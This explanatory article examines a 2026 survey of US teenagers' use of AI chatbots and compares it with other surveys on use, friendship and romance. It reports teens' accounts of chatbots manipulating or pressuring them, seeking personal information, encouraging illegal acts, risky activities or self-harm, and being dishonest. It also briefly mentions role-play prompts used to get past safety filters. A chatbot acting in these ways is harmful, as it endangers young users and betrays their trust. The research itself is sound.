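# The May 2026 national survey of US teenagers and AI chatbots: use, romance, and reports of manipulation

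## What the survey asked and what it found

In May 2026, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, two American professors of criminal justice, published a national survey of 3,466 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI chatbots. About six in ten had tried a chatbot, and roughly one in nine used one every day or nearly every day. Of those who had tried one, more than a third had turned to it for romantic companionship, and almost a quarter said they had felt manipulated or pressured by it.

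These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what users type. ChatGPT, which made them popular, came out in November 2022, when the teens surveyed were 15 or younger. According to *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, adolescents increasingly go to chatbots for social connection and may tell them about emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, and chatbot companies have faced lawsuits.

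Hinduja teaches at Florida Atlantic University and Patchin at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire. They direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, and most of their earlier surveys dealt with what teenagers do to one another online. The chatbot paper appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Adolescence*, which is easy to confuse with the *Journal of Adolescent Health*, where they published a study of teen sexting a few months earlier, also with 3,466 respondents (Galoustian, 2026, *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*). They probably collected the chatbot answers in May 2025, because the Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* gives that date for a survey of 3,500 teens of the same ages.

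The questions covered how often teens used chatbots, what they used them for, and whether they had experienced any of 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction. The two researchers compared the answers by gender, race, age and sexual orientation.

### The chatbots teenagers meet

Researchers commonly sort these products into companions and general assistants. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, are meant mainly to provide company, and they play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, can help with an essay, a recipe or a computer program. By October 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also had a product called ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT For Teens Deemed Unacceptable Risk In New AI Safety Audit* (Leong, 2026) describes an audit of that product.

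General chatbots and companion apps overlap in use, since a teenager can ask ChatGPT to play a girlfriend or ask a Character.AI character to explain fractions. For a survey in the spring of 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, defined AI companions by use rather than by product, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition included general tools like ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025).

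Some teens encounter chatbots without looking for them. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* notes that search engines, social media platforms and online games now include chatbots, so the academy considers a rule of total avoidance unrealistic. One example is My AI, the chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat.

Teens use general-purpose chatbots the most. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked teens in the fall of 2025 which chatbots they had used, more than half named ChatGPT. Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot, Character.AI and Claude followed in that order, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported. Character.AI, in fifth place, is the highest-ranked product on that list whose main business is companionship.

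### The results

The figures below come from Florida Atlantic University's press release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, and from *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026), a summary for parents on the website of ConnectSafely, an online-safety nonprofit. The summary gives more exact numbers for several of the harms. "Users" are respondents who had tried a chatbot at least once or twice.

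| What teens reported | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot at least once or twice | 60.2% | All teens |
| Used one every day or nearly every day | 11.4% | All teens |
| Used one daily | About 1 in 20 | All teens |
| Used one for entertainment | 85% | Users |
| Used one for advice or guidance | 65.6% | Users |
| Used one for friendship | 60.1% | Users |
| Used one for emotional or mental health support | 49.2% | Users |
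| Used one for romantic companionship | More than a third | Users |
| Had at least one of 13 negative experiences | 47.1% | Users |
| Chatbot asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% | Users |
| Felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot | 23.1% | Users |
| Chatbot encouraged unethical or illegal behavior | 18.7% | Users |
| Chatbot shared false information about them | 17% | Users |
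| Chatbot encouraged risky activities | Between 13% and 19% | Users |
| Chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 13–15% | Users |
| Chatbot was dishonest | 12.1% | Users |
| Chatbot was biased | 9% | Users |

Teens also described feeling monitored, being drawn into inappropriate conversations and being pressured to reveal secrets, but the university gave no figures for these. Boys and 13-year-olds reported many of the harms more often than other teens.

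The average user had about three of the five reasons for use, since the five shares add up to more than 290%. The shares for the bad experiences add up to well over twice 47.1%, the share of users who reported at least one, so those users reported more than two on average.

Hinduja described conversational AI as "not inherently dangerous" but also "not yet consistently safe for young people". He reasoned that chatbots answer each user personally and often affirm what the user has written, and that adolescents, whose critical thinking and sense of identity are still forming, may trust such replies or act on them without much questioning. He and Patchin therefore recommend safeguards.

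They also acknowledge benefits found in earlier research by others: help with learning, creative exploration, mental health assistance, and company for young people who feel isolated. The new survey listed 13 harms, but the university reported no matching list of good experiences. The closest items in the table are reasons for use, such as emotional support, which don't show whether the support was any good.

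### Shares of users and shares of all teens

Each percentage in the table is a share of either all 3,466 respondents or the 60.2% of them who had tried a chatbot, about 2,087 people. Headlines tend to leave out this base and present a share of users as a share of "teens", which makes the number of teenagers involved sound considerably larger than it is.

Converting one into the other takes a single multiplication. Friendship was a reason for 60.1% of users, and users were 60.2% of all teens:

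0.601 × 0.602 ≈ 0.362

About 36% of all the teens in the survey had used a chatbot for friendship, since 60.1% of the 2,087 users is about 1,254 people, out of 3,466 teens. The 11.4% of all teens who used a chatbot daily or nearly daily make up about 19% of users, since 60.2% of teens were users (11.4 ÷ 60.2).

Florida Atlantic University's release is inconsistent about whether 47.1% of chatbot users or 47.1% of all teens had at least one harmful experience. At the top, the university attributed such experiences to nearly half of users, but further down it gave the figure as a share of "the teens surveyed". The 47.1% would equal 28% of all teens if it is a share of users, but 78% of users if it is a share of all teens. It is almost certainly a share of users, because Gallagher also reported it that way and Hinduja spoke of nearly half of "young users".

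### What kind of evidence this is

Everything in the table is what teenagers reported about themselves. The 23.1% figure counts those who said they felt manipulated, and nobody looked at what the chatbots had written to them. There is hardly another way to measure a feeling, but behavior can be recorded directly. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, for example, is based on the keystrokes that young people typed into chatbots. Self-reported figures can be too high or too low. Writing about the pair's sexting study in *New sexting study reveals an “alarming” reality for teens who share explicit*, Dolan (2026) noted that embarrassment or fear may keep some teens from answering truthfully, even when researchers promise anonymity.

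The published results are also cross-sectional, meaning that they come from questioning people once. If teens who talk to a chatbot every day turned out to be lonelier than the rest, we couldn't tell from these results whether loneliness led them to the chatbot, the chatbot crowded out their friends, or something else, such as a move to a new school, caused both. A single survey also can't show a trend, but repeating it with the same method can, as Hinduja and Patchin did with sexting in 2019 and 2025.

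Pollsters keep panels of people who have agreed to take surveys, from which they can draw a sample, and they recruit people to these panels in two quite different ways.

To build a probability panel, a pollster picks households at random and tries to recruit them. The Pew Research Center's *A Majority of Teens Have Experienced Some Form of Cyberbullying* drew on one such panel, AmeriSpeak, whose staff contact the chosen households by mail, by telephone and in person. Because each household has a known, nonzero chance of selection, statisticians can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the country as a whole. For its survey of teens, social media and chatbots, the Pew Research Center (2025) reached 1,458 teenagers through parents who belonged to another probability panel, recruited mainly by random sampling of home addresses.

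People join an opt-in panel by signing up themselves, usually for payment. It is cheaper and quicker to use than a probability panel, but nobody knows what chance a given teenager had of ending up in it. Polling firms partly make up for this with quotas. They admit set numbers of, for example, girls, 15-year-olds and Southerners, so that the sample matches the population on those traits. The sample may still differ on other traits, such as time spent online, which is an obvious worry for a survey about chatbots. Some pollsters combine the two methods. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2025), for a poll of teens aged 13 to 17, lists both a probability panel and non-probability sources.

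### What the release leaves out

Florida Atlantic University called the chatbot sample nationally representative but did not explain how the researchers had recruited it. For a 2023 survey on cyberbullying and trauma, the same researchers hired a marketing research firm to email invitations (Hinduja and Patchin, 2025). Of the people sampled, 51% met the criteria for age, race, gender and region, and 15% of those chose to complete the questionnaire, which took 23 minutes on average. The 2025 sexting survey, which also had 3,466 respondents, used quotas for the same four traits, according to Dolan. An online quota sample is therefore the most likely design for the chatbot survey too, though this is an inference.

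The exact wording of the questions is also missing, and several of the results depend on it. "Manipulated or pressured" could mean that a chatbot begged the user to stay, that it pushed a paid subscription, or anything else the teen chose to count. Romantic companionship could include five minutes of joke flirtation. The time span matters too, because more teens will say yes if asked whether something has ever happened than if asked about a recent period. The two researchers' 2023 survey asked about cyberbullying in the previous 30 days, with answers from "never" to "many times". The release also leaves at least one of the 13 harms on the list unnamed.

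Gallagher first presented 18.7% as the share of users whom a chatbot had encouraged to do something unethical or illegal, but a few lines later used the same figure for teens who use role-play prompts to get around a chatbot's safety filters. The university's account supports the first meaning.

The biggest gap in the release is the lack of information about what Hinduja and Patchin told respondents counted as a "chatbot". In a November 2025 survey of people aged 12 to 21, the research organization RAND told respondents that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, My AI and Character.AI all counted, AJMC (2026) reported. Gallagher treated "conversational AI chatbots", the study's term, as another name for AI companions, while the university wrote of teens using them for school, entertainment and support. A 15-year-old who had only asked ChatGPT about the French Revolution might or might not have reported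 using a chatbot, depending on the definition.

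## How many teens use chatbots, and how often

Hinduja and Patchin's 60.2% includes everyone who had used a chatbot at least once or twice, from teens who tried ChatGPT once to those who write to a Character.AI character every night. Two other national surveys from 2025 gave 64% and 72%, and a study of what teenagers typed on their phones and tablets gave about 45%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

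### What counts as using a chatbot

The number of teenagers counted as having used a chatbot depends on the survey. Surveys could differ on whether to count a teenager who has asked ChatGPT a single homework question, one who chats with Snapchat's My AI, one who only reads the AI-written summaries above search results, or one who role-played on Character.AI for a month and then quit.

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports the results of the Pew Research Center's survey. Pew first asked teens how much they had heard about AI chatbots. The 5% who had heard nothing skipped the other chatbot questions, and Pew counted them as non-users. It asked everyone else whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai".

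Common Sense Media instead asked about AI companions, using its broad definition. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reproduces the full definition, which respondents read first. It included ChatGPT and Claude only when a teen used them as companions, and it excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used records from children's mobile devices instead of survey questions. They looked for apps made mainly for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content on request, and counted a child as a user after at least one minute of active typing in such an app.

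The only phrase known from Hinduja and Patchin's survey is "at least once or twice", so the entries in that column of the table are guesses.

| Teenager | Hinduja and Patchin | Faverio and Sidoti (Pew) | Robb and Mann (Common Sense Media) | Maheux and colleagues (device records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT one homework question | Yes, if general-purpose chatbots counted | Could answer either way | No | Only after a minute of typing in the app |
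| Chats with My AI in Snapchat | Probably | Yes, if the teen thinks of My AI as a chatbot | Yes, if the chats are personal | Probably not, since Snapchat is mainly a messaging app |
| Reads AI summaries above search results | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |
| Role-played on Character.AI for a month, then stopped | Yes | Could answer either way | Yes | Yes in the app, no in a web browser |

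Pew's wording, "Do you ever use", is about habits, so a teen who typed one question into ChatGPT last winter could truthfully answer no. Hinduja and Patchin's threshold of once or twice includes that teen. All else equal, their share should therefore have been higher than Pew's, but it was slightly lower.

My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, could matter a good deal because 55% of the teens in Pew's survey used Snapchat. Pew asked about six chatbots by name, but My AI was not one of them. Teens who had only used My AI had to decide for themselves whether it counted as a chatbot like ChatGPT or Copilot.

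Including AI search summaries would change the totals most. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that about 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes. Leaving them out makes sense because reading one involves no conversation. A survey that asked about using "AI" in general would count these readers, so its figure would not be comparable with any of the figures here.

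### Three surveys side by side

All three surveys covered Americans aged 13 to 17.

| | Hinduja and Patchin | Robb and Mann | Faverio and Sidoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Probably May 2025 | April 30 to May 14, 2025 | September 25 to October 9, 2025 |
| Teens | 3,466 | 1,060 | 1,458 |
| Recruitment | Not stated, probably an online quota sample | 719 from a probability panel, 341 from an opt-in source | Probability panel, through parents |
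| Subject of the question | "Conversational AI chatbots" | "AI companions" | AI chatbots |
| Had used or ever use | 60.2% | 72% | 64% |
| Daily | About 5% | 13% | 28% |
| Daily or nearly daily | 11.4% | Not an answer option | Not an answer option |

Pew's is the most carefully drawn of the three samples, though most of the people approached along the way dropped out. The polling company Ipsos, which runs the panel, supplies internet access to households that lack it and interviewed teens in English and Spanish. It invited 3,516 panel members whom it knew to be parents of a teenager, and 1,458 pairs of parent and teen finished, after 449 parents had declined to let Ipsos contact their child. The losses had begun years before. Only about 8% of the people whom Ipsos asked to join the panel had agreed, and a third of those were still active when the survey started. Of the parents invited, 264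 turned out not to qualify, and 45% of the rest completed the survey together with their teen. The overall response rate was therefore

0.08 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. Pew weighted the answers so that the sample matched the country on age, sex, race, income and several other traits. Weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as how strict the parents are about screens.

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted the Common Sense Media survey in English only. NORC drew about two-thirds of the teens from its probability panel, AmeriSpeak, where the overall response rate was 10.3%. The rest came from Prodege, a company that finds respondents through emails, phone alerts and banner ads. NORC adjusted the weights of the Prodege teens to reduce the bias this kind of recruitment can introduce, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points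 for the full sample.

Hinduja and Patchin's 60.2% is close to Pew's 64%. The gap of 3.8 points is only slightly larger than Pew's margin of error, 3.3 points, and some of it may be growth, because Pew's survey came four or five months later. Pew had not asked teens about their overall use of chatbots before, but among adults, the share using them rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). At that pace, two-thirds of a point a month, teen use would have grown by about three points between the two surveys, which is most of the gap.

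The two surveys agree less on which teens use chatbots. According to Florida Atlantic University, boys in Hinduja and Patchin's sample were significantly more likely than girls to have used one, Hispanic teens were less likely to have done so than white, Black or multiracial teens, and age made no meaningful difference. Pew found almost no gap between boys (63%) and girls (64%). Roughly seven in ten Hispanic and Black teens in Pew's survey used chatbots, compared with 58% of white teens. Use was also higher among older teens, at 68% of those aged 15 to 17 compared with 57% of those aged 13 and 14.

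On each of these points, the other evidence either agrees with Pew's or doesn't address the question. In the Common Sense Media survey, girls were slightly more likely than boys to have used an AI companion: 25% of girls and 31% of boys never had. The device records also show use rising with age. Hinduja and Patchin may have asked about a somewhat different set of products, or their sample may have contained an unusual mix of boys and younger teens. Either way, two surveys can reach nearly the same total by counting rather different teenagers, so the closeness of 60.2% to 64% supports the new survey less than it first appears to.

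The products that a survey question brings to mind can affect which teenagers it identifies as chatbot users. In Pew's survey, teens from households earning $75,000 or more were more likely than those from poorer households to use ChatGPT, but less likely to use Character.AI (7% compared with 14%).

### Why more teens had used "companions" than chatbots

Common Sense Media found in the spring that 72% of teens had used AI companions, while Pew found in the fall that 64% had used any chatbot. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so Pew's figure should be at least as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point difference, since the combined margin of error is about 5.3 points.

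A large part of the 72% must be teens who had used ChatGPT or something like it, because dedicated companion apps have far too few users to account for the figure. Only 9% of teens in Pew's survey used Character.AI. In the device records of Maheux and colleagues, at most 423 of the 6,488 children (6.5%) used any of the seven companion apps with ten or more users. That sample included young children, which lowers the share, but not by enough to explain the difference from 72%.

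Robb and Mann's definition made it easy for ChatGPT users to say they had used an AI companion. It listed things people do with companions, including chatting about their day, their interests or anything else on their mind, and getting another perspective on a difficult situation. Many teens have done something like this with ChatGPT, even if they only asked about a football trade. A list of activities also helps people remember what they have done. Pew gave its respondents three product names and no activities, so a teen who had asked ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend might not have thought of that as using a chatbot.

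Common Sense Media asked teens how often they interacted with AI companions, and the 72% includes everyone who gave an answer other than "never," even those who had tried one only once. Asking "how often" also implies some contact, which makes "never" slightly harder to give as an answer than a plain "no."

Some teens probably overlooked the exclusion of homework help, which came at the end of the definition. Robb and Mann list as a limitation that respondents may have confused general AI use with companion use, inflating the figures. One of their results supports this. When asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% of all respondents chose "as a tool or program", while 33% chose at least one social use, such as conversation practice or friendship.

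The 341 teens from the opt-in source may also have raised the figure, if people who take online surveys for rewards are keener on chatbots. NORC's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but outsiders can't check how well it worked without separate results for the two parts of the sample. The definition and the question form seem like they could account for the eight-point difference on their own.

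The 72% is therefore roughly the share of teens who recalled at least one fairly personal or playful exchange with an AI, plus some who were thinking of their homework. A single chat with ChatGPT is enough for a teen to be counted. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) overstated what the figure shows. In it, the organization's founder, James Steyer, spoke of a generation "replacing human connection with machines", which is a lot to conclude from this count.

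Questions that name chatbots and companions together have given similar shares. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026), which summarizes the child-safety nonprofit's survey, reports a share of three in four teens. Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports newer Common Sense Media data that put the share at nearly three-quarters of young people by age 13.

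It is therefore hard to tell from Hinduja and Patchin's 60.2% whether their respondents had companions or chatbots in general in mind. In the other two surveys, the figure for companions was higher than the figure for chatbots in general, the opposite of what one might expect.

### What "almost daily" means

About 1 in 20 teens use chatbots daily, and 11.4% use one "every day or nearly every day", according to the text of Florida Atlantic University's release. The release's headline contradicts this by stating that 11.4% use them daily. If the larger group simply combines daily and nearly daily users, about 6.4% of all teens, more than half of that group, use a chatbot nearly every day.

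"Nearly every day" has no fixed meaning. A girl who opens ChatGPT five days a week, on school nights only, might call that nearly every day, or she might choose something like "a few times a week" if the list contained it. The loose category is still useful because few people count how often they use a chatbot, but a headline that shortened it to "every day" would overstate use.

About 19% of users talked to chatbots daily or nearly daily, including about 8% who did so every day. The rest used them less often, and some may have tried one only once or twice. The reports of harm can't have come only from daily or nearly daily users. Of the roughly 2,087 users, 47.1%, or about 983, reported at least one bad experience, but only about 395 used chatbots daily or nearly daily. Even if all 395 reported one, about 588 of the roughly 1,692 less frequent users, or more than a third, must have done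 so too.

Journalists have also misreported how often teens use AI companions in the Common Sense Media survey. Axios first wrote that more than half of the teens who use companions do so every day, then corrected this to at least a few times a month. Even the corrected sentence slightly understates the result, because the 52% in Robb and Mann's results is a share of all teens. Among those who had used a companion, the share is about 72%. Of all teens, 8% used companions several times a day and 5% once a day, for a total of 13% who used them daily. The most common pattern was a few times a week, at 21%.

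Pew's figure for daily use is far higher, at 28% of all teens: 4% used chatbots almost constantly, 12% several times a day and 12% about once a day. Another 18% used them several times a week and 18% less often. Among users alone, 44% were daily users, compared with 19% in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, even though the 19% includes teens who used them "nearly every day". Pew's 28% is about two and a half times the 11.4% of all teens in that survey who used chatbots daily or nearly every day, and more than five times the 1 in 20 who used them every day.

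Growth between spring and fall could explain only a small part of this difference. Adult use took two years to rise by half, and teens would have had to more than double their daily use in about five months. If Hinduja and Patchin did collect their answers in May, there was also no school holiday to lower the spring figure. The probable recruitment method doesn't explain the difference either. Members of an opt-in panel spend time online almost by definition, so such a sample should contain more daily chatbot users than Pew's.

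A more plausible explanation is that the surveys measured different kinds of chatbot use. If many of Hinduja and Patchin's respondents took "conversational AI chatbots" to mean companions, then some who used ChatGPT for schoolwork every day would not have reported it. Their 11.4% is close to the 13% who used companions daily in the Common Sense Media survey, which took place in roughly the same weeks. But the 13% counts only daily use, so it should be compared with the 1 in 20, which is a looser match.

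The answer options probably contributed. Three of Pew's five options meant daily use or more: "almost constantly", "several times a day" and "about once a day". People who are unsure how often they do something tend to take the list as a hint about what is normal and choose an option near the middle, which on Pew's list is "about once a day". The word "about" also means that the girl who uses ChatGPT only on school nights could reasonably pick that option. Hinduja and Patchin's full list is unknown, but it included at least one option for very rare use. If it had more options at the low end and fewer at the high end, the same teenagers would have looked like lighter users.

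Pew's 28% is the better estimate of how many teens use any AI chatbot about once a day or more, because its question wording, answer options and recruitment method are public and its data are slightly newer. The 11.4% may be a fair estimate of something narrower. The two figures are not a trend, so they don't show that daily use more than doubled over the summer.

### What the devices recorded

Maheux and colleagues avoided the errors of self-report by using data from Aura, a company that sells an app parents use to monitor their children's devices. Five of the eight authors worked for Aura, and the other three were at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Their article appeared in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in February 2026.

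Aura's app can replace a device's on-screen keyboard with one that records when a child types and in which app. For ChatGPT only, the researchers also detected use with data from the app's virtual private network, which carries a device's internet traffic. They combined the records from all of a child's monitored devices.

The records run from September 1, 2024, to April 1, 2025, excluding Thanksgiving week and the winter break. Of 8,218 children with any keyboard data, the researchers kept the 6,488 who had at least 14 days of it, including 10 school days. These children were 4 to 17 years old and contributed an average of about 141 days each. The researchers knew their year of birth and, for a fifth of them, their state, but not their sex, race or family income.

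| Age | Children | Used a generative AI app | Used one for at least 3 minutes in total | Mean time per day, users only | Median time per day, users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 215 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 0.17 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 8–9 | 522 | 9.4% | 6.9% | 0.63 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 10–12 | 2,366 | 20.5% | 15.9% | 2.50 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 13–14 | 2,139 | 42.0% | 34.7% | 2.45 minutes | 10 seconds |
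| 15–17 | 1,246 | 50.4% | 41.7% | 2.33 minutes | 17 seconds |
| All | 6,488 | 31.9% | 25.9% | 2.37 minutes | 11 seconds |

Among teens of the ages the surveys covered, 1,527 of 3,385 (45%) had used a generative AI app. Almost a fifth of all the users had spent less than three minutes on such apps over the whole period.

The median user, with half of the others above and half below, averaged 11 seconds a day on generative AI apps, or about 25 minutes over the 141 days. Three-quarters of users averaged less than a minute a day. The mean is about 13 times the median because a few children spent a very long time on the apps. The heaviest user averaged almost three hours a day overall, and one user reached four hours and 46 minutes on weekend days.

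Maheux and colleagues wrote in their summary that the heaviest users spent over 40 minutes a day on these apps, but their detailed results show that this figure is for weekend days. The equivalent for all days is about 34 minutes. Both figures are three standard deviations above the mean, and the researchers did not report how many children exceeded them. The mean limits how many could have. Users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, and if more than 7% of them had averaged at least 34 minutes, their time alone would have made the mean higher (2.37 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.07). So at most about 145 of the 2,072 users, or 2% of all the children, used the apps that heavily, and the real number may be much smaller.

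Generative AI accounted for only 0.4% of the children's smartphone use. They spent a minute and a half on it for every 100 minutes on social apps. Children who used social apps more also tended to use AI more, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match).

The times of day when teens use generative AI apps fit schoolwork fairly well. About 40% of those aged 15 to 17 had used one after school at some point, 38% during school hours, and 22% between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. Heavy use looked different, since the longest usage times among children aged 10 to 14 were at weekends.

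### What the records leave out

Maheux and colleagues could not see what children did in a web browser or what they said aloud to a chatbot. They also left out apps in which AI is a side feature. A teen who uses ChatGPT on a school laptop, talks to it in the car and writes to My AI in Snapchat could have been counted as a non-user.

The list of apps suggests that this happened often. ChatGPT was far ahead in both the device records, with 79% of the users, and Pew's survey, but the order below it differs. In Pew's survey, 23% of teens used Google's Gemini and 9% used Character.AI. In the device records, Character.AI had 128 users and Gemini had 60. PolyBuzz, a companion app that Pew did not ask about by name, had 172. Meta AI, which a fifth of teens in Pew's survey used, is not among the 17 apps with ten or more users. This is probably because people often reach Gemini through a browser and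 Meta AI through Instagram or WhatsApp, whereas they install companion apps and type into them. The records therefore undercount general-purpose chatbots much more than companions, and overstate the companions' share.

The minutes are probably too low as well, because the keyboard data records only typing. A teen who types one line and spends five minutes reading the reply may add only a few seconds to the total. The network data for ChatGPT may make up for some of this.

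The families were also self-selected. The parents had chosen to buy a monitoring app, at roughly $5 to $16 a month, and somebody in the family had to switch on the special keyboard. The researchers wrote that using existing data without asking for volunteers removed self-selection bias, but it removed only the bias that would have come from volunteering for the study. They acknowledged later in the same article that such parents probably watch their children more closely than most and may be better off. Aura's app can also restrict what a child does, which would lower use further.

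In the researchers' device records, 42% of the younger teens and 50% of the older ones used generative AI chatbots. The researchers took some comfort from an earlier survey in which 51% of people aged 13 to 18 reported using them. But survey respondents could count browser use, which the device records missed, so the figures should differ. Their similarity may be the result of errors in opposite directions canceling out. The researchers' other conclusion, that their shares are probably too low, is safer. It fits with Pew's 64%, though Pew's survey also began almost six months after the records ended.

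The records can't resolve the disagreement over daily use because Maheux and colleagues reported minutes per day averaged over the whole period, but not how many days each child opened a chatbot. The typical user aged 15 to 17 averaged 17 seconds a day, which could be one short question every evening or two minutes every Sunday. A teen may therefore need to do very little to count as a daily user. Of the 28% who were daily users in Pew's survey, some were online with a chatbot for hours, and others may have typed a single line about their chemistry homework.

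## Friendship and romance with a chatbot

In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 60.1% of chatbot users had turned to a chatbot for friendship, and more than a third had turned to one for romantic companionship. Two other surveys that asked about flirting or romance with a chatbot found rates about a third as high as this romance figure. Much of the difference probably comes from how teens interpreted the questions.

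### What "romantic companionship" can mean

Romance can enter a teenager's chats in at least four ways. A boy might ask ChatGPT for advice about a girl who answers his texts with one word. A girl might take turns writing lines of a love story with a vampire character on Character.AI. Two friends might tell Snapchat's My AI that they love it, just to see how it replies. A teen might think of one character as a boyfriend or girlfriend for months and feel guilty about logging off.

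The survey result for "romantic companionship" doesn't show how many respondents had an AI boyfriend, which is what most people will picture when they read the term. The question from the boy with the one-word texts fits better under advice, which Hinduja and Patchin listed as a separate reason for use. The vampire story and the joke with My AI could have gone under entertainment. But teens could give several reasons, so any of these users could have reported romance as well.

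According to Gallagher, 85% of users named entertainment as a reason for use. Even if all of the other 15% sought romance, more than half of the romance group must have named entertainment too. By the same arithmetic, so must at least three-quarters of the friendship group. This doesn't prove that the romance was only a game, because the same teen can use Character.AI for fun at some times and for comfort at others.

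About one in five of all teens surveyed (a third of 60.2%), or roughly 700 of the 3,466 respondents, had sought romance with a chatbot. This includes teens who flirted with a chatbot once as well as those who do so every night. About 19% of users opened a chatbot daily or nearly daily, so even if all of them had sought romance, over two-fifths of the romance group would have been less frequent users. Some of these less frequent users may be attached to an AI boyfriend they chat with twice a week, but many were probably doing something more casual.

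"Friendship" is just as vague. It could mean telling ChatGPT about a bad day, playing a game with a cartoon character, or having no other friend to talk to, and the figure doesn't distinguish lonely teenagers from those who just like to chat.

### Surveys that asked something more specific

The child-safety nonprofit Thorn asked about advice and flirting separately. Its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 young people aged 9 to 17 from opt-in panels in November and December 2025. Two-thirds (67%) had used a chatbot. Of those, 31% had used one to talk or seek advice about romantic feelings or relationships, and 11% had used one for "flirty, romantic, or sexual conversations".

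The 31% is a share of the 67%, not of all minors. Thorn's *youth perspectives survey 2025*, a summary on its website, gives the share of all minors as 21%, which matches 31% of 67%.

Thorn's sample covered different ages from Hinduja and Patchin's, but that can't explain the gap between 11% and more than a third. Teenage chatbot users made up about 42% of Thorn's sample, and minors who had flirted or had romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot made up about 7%. Even if all of them were 13 or older, they would be only about 17% of the teenage chatbot users.

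Common Sense Media's survey had nearly the same result as Thorn's. Robb and Mann found that 33% of all teens used companions for social interaction and relationships of some kind. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from California's school boards association (CSBA), lists only 8% as using them for romantic or flirtatious interactions and 9% as a friend or best friend. Since 72% of the teens had used a companion, the 8% is about 11% of users.

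In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) asked about an actual "romantic relationship" with AI. They work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights in technology. They surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 online from June to August 2025, using quotas and weights to match the country's students in those grades. Of these students, 19% said that they *or a friend* had talked with AI in the past school year to have a romantic relationship.

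The friend makes a large difference. Suppose that a share p of students had such a relationship, that every student thought of exactly one friend, and that friends were no more alike than strangers. The share answering yes would be

1 − (1 − p)² = 0.19

which gives p = 0.10, or 10%. With five friends in mind instead of one, p falls to about 3.5%. The real share could be higher than these estimates, because friends tend to resemble each other and may keep an AI girlfriend secret. But it can't be higher than 19% unless students hid their own relationships too.

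Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) kept this qualification in the rest of its headline and in the text, though it widened "a friend" to "someone they know". The Center for Democracy & Technology's newsletter also mentioned the friend. A report that leaves out the friend wrongly implies that one in five students has an AI partner.

| What the researchers asked about | Survey | Share of users | Share of everyone surveyed |
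|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic companionship | Hinduja and Patchin | More than a third | About 20% |
| Talk or advice about romantic feelings or relationships | Thorn | 31% | 21% |
| Flirty, romantic or sexual conversations | Thorn | 11% | About 7% |
| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | Robb and Mann | About 11% | 8% |
| A romantic relationship, their own or a friend's | Laird and colleagues | Not available | 19% |
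| Advice on relationships of any kind, for themselves or a friend | Laird and colleagues | Not available | 43% |
| Friendship | Hinduja and Patchin | 60.1% | About 36% |
| As a friend or best friend | Robb and Mann | About one in eight | 9% |
| As a friend or companion, for themselves or a friend | Laird and colleagues | Not available | 42% |

Hinduja and Patchin's figures are about three times as high as the others for romance and almost five times as high as Robb and Mann's for friendship. One explanation is that their respondents counted asking for advice about a crush as romance. Thorn's two groups, those who sought advice and those who flirted, together make up between 31% and 42% of its users, depending on how much they overlap. Hinduja and Patchin's "more than a third" falls inside that range.

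The form of the question may also matter, because people generally say yes to more things when a survey asks about each one in turn than when they tick boxes on a list, as Thorn's respondents did. Hinduja and Patchin's users gave about three of the five reasons on average, which would fit being asked about each reason separately. Embarrassment could also have lowered Thorn's 11%, because Thorn put "romantic" in the same answer as "sexual". But that wouldn't explain why Robb and Mann got the same share with an answer that didn't mention sex.

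Laird and colleagues treat these conversations as a risk that grows with schools' use of AI. Among students who reported many uses of AI in their classes, 32% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 9% of those who reported few or none. But reports of friendship, mental health support and escape from real life rose in the same way, from about a quarter to about 60%. It seems more likely that some students report more of everything because they are keen on AI or inclined to say yes.

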